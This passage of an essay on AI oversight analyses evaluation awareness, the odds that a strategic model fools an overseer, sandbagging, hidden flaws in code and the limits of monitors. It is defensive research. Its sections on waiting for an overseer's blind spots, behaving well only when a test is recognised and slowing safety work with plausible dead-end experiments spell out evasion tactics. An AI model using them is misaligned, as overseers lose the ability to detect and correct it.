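In forecasting rather than judging, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. People are therefore often a more independent check than another model, at least on questions they understand.

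### Models that recognise tests

An image attack works equally well whether or not researchers are measuring it, but a strategic AI might behave well during tests and badly elsewhere. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It can distort the trend in test results across models as well as the results for a single model, because more capable models may recognise more tests.

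The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, so the measured rate is its misbehaviour rate elsewhere multiplied by the share of tests it fails to recognise.

| Model | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour when it sees no test | Misbehaviour measured in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Newer | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Newest | 95% | 40% | 2% |

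The measured rate falls by a factor of nine while the real rate doubles. More tests of the same kind would measure the apparent decline more precisely without revealing the increase.

Models can recognise when they are being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, mostly when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the result as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (summarised in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

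A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and saying that it suspects a test is an imperfect sign that it has recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured awareness in open models in six ways and found that the results were barely correlated, so a model could score low on one measure and high on another. The measures fell into three loosely connected groups: how models behaved, what their internal activity represented, and how much they responded to safety-related wording. The paper recommends rewriting tests to resemble real use, varying their templates, and reporting results separately for each kind of cue.

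OpenAI's improving results on one test show how hard such results are to interpret. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it was authorised to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The drop could reflect much better behaviour, greater awareness of being tested, or both. OpenAI wrote in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

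Zero failures would leave some doubt even if no model could recognise a test. After n representative trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. If a model recognises the trials as tests, they are not representative, and the calculation does not apply.

Developers can make real use hard to distinguish from a test, so that a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well even in real use. This works only while the model remains unsure, and the opportunities to do the most damage may be the hardest to imitate in a test.

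### Few attempts and a price for failure

Several differences favour the overseer. In deployment, a model normally has no access to its overseer's gradients and cannot submit the same work a thousand times. Its failed attempts to fool the overseer may also have consequences, whereas an attacker with a copy of an image classifier can fail repeatedly in private.

Suppose that each attempt passes with probability q. If an attempt fails, people recognise it as a deliberate attempt and stop the model with probability d. Otherwise the model tries again. Let S be the chance that it eventually succeeds. It either passes now or fails unrecognised and is back where it started, so

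S = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)S

and therefore

S = q / (q + (1 − q)d).

| Chance of stopping the model after a failure (d) | Eventual success if q = 1% | Eventual success if q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

An overseer that is ten times as accurate is no safer if people are also ten times less likely to act on a failure. Benchmarks for overseers measure something like accuracy, but how likely people are to act on a failure depends mostly on the organisation around the overseer.

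The value of d may be quite low. Code reviewers reject much honest work for ordinary bugs, and a well-disguised deliberate flaw looks like an ordinary bug. A reviewer may reject it without anyone suspecting intent, and the model then gets another attempt. Developers could raise d by treating every serious bug as a possible attack, but they would spend most of their time investigating honest mistakes. Adjusting the training after a failed check and trying again does not end the attempts either.

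The formula also assumes that q stays constant, which understates the risk because an attacker can learn from failed attempts. One member of Gleave's team adapted the KataGo attack to Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error, and then beat it often. If q starts at 1% and doubles after each failure until it reaches 100%, the eventual chance of success at d = 10% is 59% instead of 9.2%.

Choosing when to try has a similar effect. An overseer that misses 1% of bad outputs on average may miss half of them on some unusual kind of task. A model that can recognise such tasks and wait for one before trying would have a q of 50%. Even with d = 100%, half of such models would succeed. A developer therefore needs to know how an overseer's errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

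Restricting what the overseen model knows about its overseer should lower q, though Gleave advises against relying on secrecy.

### Outputs that have to work

An adversarial image only has to make the classifier give a wrong label, while a hidden flaw in a program has to pass review and still work when someone triggers it. In Backdoor Code, one of the oversight games, weaker models often failed to produce a flaw that worked. Many changes that would confuse a reviewer would also break the flaw, so the attacker has fewer options than the length of the program suggests.

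This protection is absent when passing is the only aim, as in reinforcement learning on a judge's scores. It is also weak against a model that merely does worse work than it could. For example, a model could slow down a safety project by running plausible experiments that lead nowhere, which would not require a working exploit.

Text may also be easier to defend than pictures because it is discrete. Gleave asked Carlini about this after the talk, and Carlini thought it might be, since a picture has something like a million continuous inputs, while a text has perhaps a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

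Small changes to a text give an attacker far fewer options than small changes to an image, and a reader can see each change to the text. If an attacker may move each of a picture's 150,528 values by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are 17 options per value and about 10^185,000 permitted pictures. If an attacker may replace any five tokens in a 1,000-token text, there are about 10^38 permitted texts. Both numbers are far too large for anyone to try every option.

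An overseen model writes the whole text rather than just five tokens, so it can choose from about 10^5,000 possible texts. Most of these are gibberish, but a capable model can generate sensible ones directly.

### Overseers that can do more than give a label

An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, whereas an overseer can pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall. A developer who accepted only unanimous verdicts would therefore make far fewer errors, but would have to settle the remaining cases, roughly two thirds of the total, some other way. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

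Abstaining is less reliable against an attacker, because adversarial inputs often make a system confident in a wrong output. GoogLeNet assigned a probability near 100% to the wrong label for an altered panda image, and KataGo did the same for winning games it was about to lose. An overseer that abstains only when its confidence is low would have accepted both wrong outputs. It would need another way to recognise unusual inputs, or it would have to abstain at random on some of the cases that look fine.

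Unlike an image classifier, an overseer can also ask questions, run the code or demand a simpler solution. This limits the attacker, because an explanation has to be consistent with the work and with the answers to later questions. But the debate experiments show that a persuasive model may benefit from being allowed to talk, especially if no opponent points out its errors.

Some overseers read a model's internal activity instead of its outputs. Gleave sees a reason for optimism in the fact that a model does not directly control its parameters, as it does its outputs, but describes two ways this approach could fail. First, a model that influences the data it learns from, as models often do in reinforcement learning, may indirectly influence its own parameters. Second, if developers train a model until its internal activity looks acceptable to the overseer, a hidden code in that activity may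 still determine what the model does.

Gradient masking is a precedent, since some image classifiers trained against small attacks learned it instead of becoming robust, and attacks prepared on other networks still fooled them. Reading internal activity is therefore safest as a final check that plays no part in training. Even then, false alarms can be a problem, as they were for the lie detector in the previous section.

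### Shaping what the attacker wants

An attack algorithm always attacks, but developers can try to train the overseen model to have no motive to deceive anyone. If one model in 100 ever deliberately attempts deception and an overseer misses 10% of such attempts, the chance that a given model makes an attempt and succeeds the first time is 0.1%. Cutting either number by a factor of ten reduces that chance equally, but better motives also help where there is no oversight.

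The method of oversight can also affect a model's motives. Gleave points out that in imitative iterated distillation and amplification, a model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid asking them questions that would make them fail. The method's weakness is that one bad answer can spread to every answer that builds on it.

The two factors are not independent. Developers shape a model's motives partly with scores from overseers, so an overseer that rewards deceptive answers may produce a model that later attacks it. Developers also measure motives with tests that a model may recognise. Later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 tended to merely follow their grader, and a model that does this could pass such tests.

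### When no single failure is catastrophic

Much of the work that AI systems do is low-stakes, meaning that no single mistake matters much. One can object that worst-case robustness is the wrong standard for such work. Suppose that a customer-service model handles 10,000 refunds a day and finds a way to overpay $5 on 1% of them without its overseer noticing. The company loses $500 a day. If it finds the error after a month, it has lost $15,000 and can retrain the model. The harm depends on the average loss and the time it takes to notice, so an overseer can be useful even if a determined attacker could always fool it.

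Gleave accepts much of this. Robustness would count as solved under the essay's standard even if attackers temporarily diverted most of an AI's resources, as long as the harm was not permanent and the attackers eventually ran out of exploits.

Much depends on those conditions. The company in the example has to notice the overpayments, which requires somebody to compare refunds with receipts. The errors also have to stay small in total. But thousands of copies of one model may use the same exploit on the same day, and a long series of slightly biased research results could lead a developer to trust a bad overseer, even if no single result mattered.

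High-stakes decisions are different because nobody can learn from the first failure. If one failure would cost $10 billion and an overseer lets through one in a million bad decisions, 10,000 attempts a year still have an expected annual cost of $100 million. This estimate assumes that the attempts are no better at getting past the overseer than those used to measure its error rate, but a strategic AI would try to make them better.

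A good record on low-stakes decisions is little help in predicting how a strategic AI will act when the stakes are high, because it could process a million refunds correctly and misbehave only when given a large transfer. The same record can be more informative about an honest but fallible model, which makes similar kinds of mistakes whatever the stakes.

Developers can, however, make some of an overseer's mistakes less harmful. A delay before a transfer takes effect, a backup that the model cannot delete, or a limit on how much one approval can release gives people time to discover that the overseer was wrong. These measures protect against the overseer's unknown weaknesses, which better benchmark scores cannot do. They do not work for irreversible actions, such as publishing dangerous information, or for failures that stay hidden until the delay is over.
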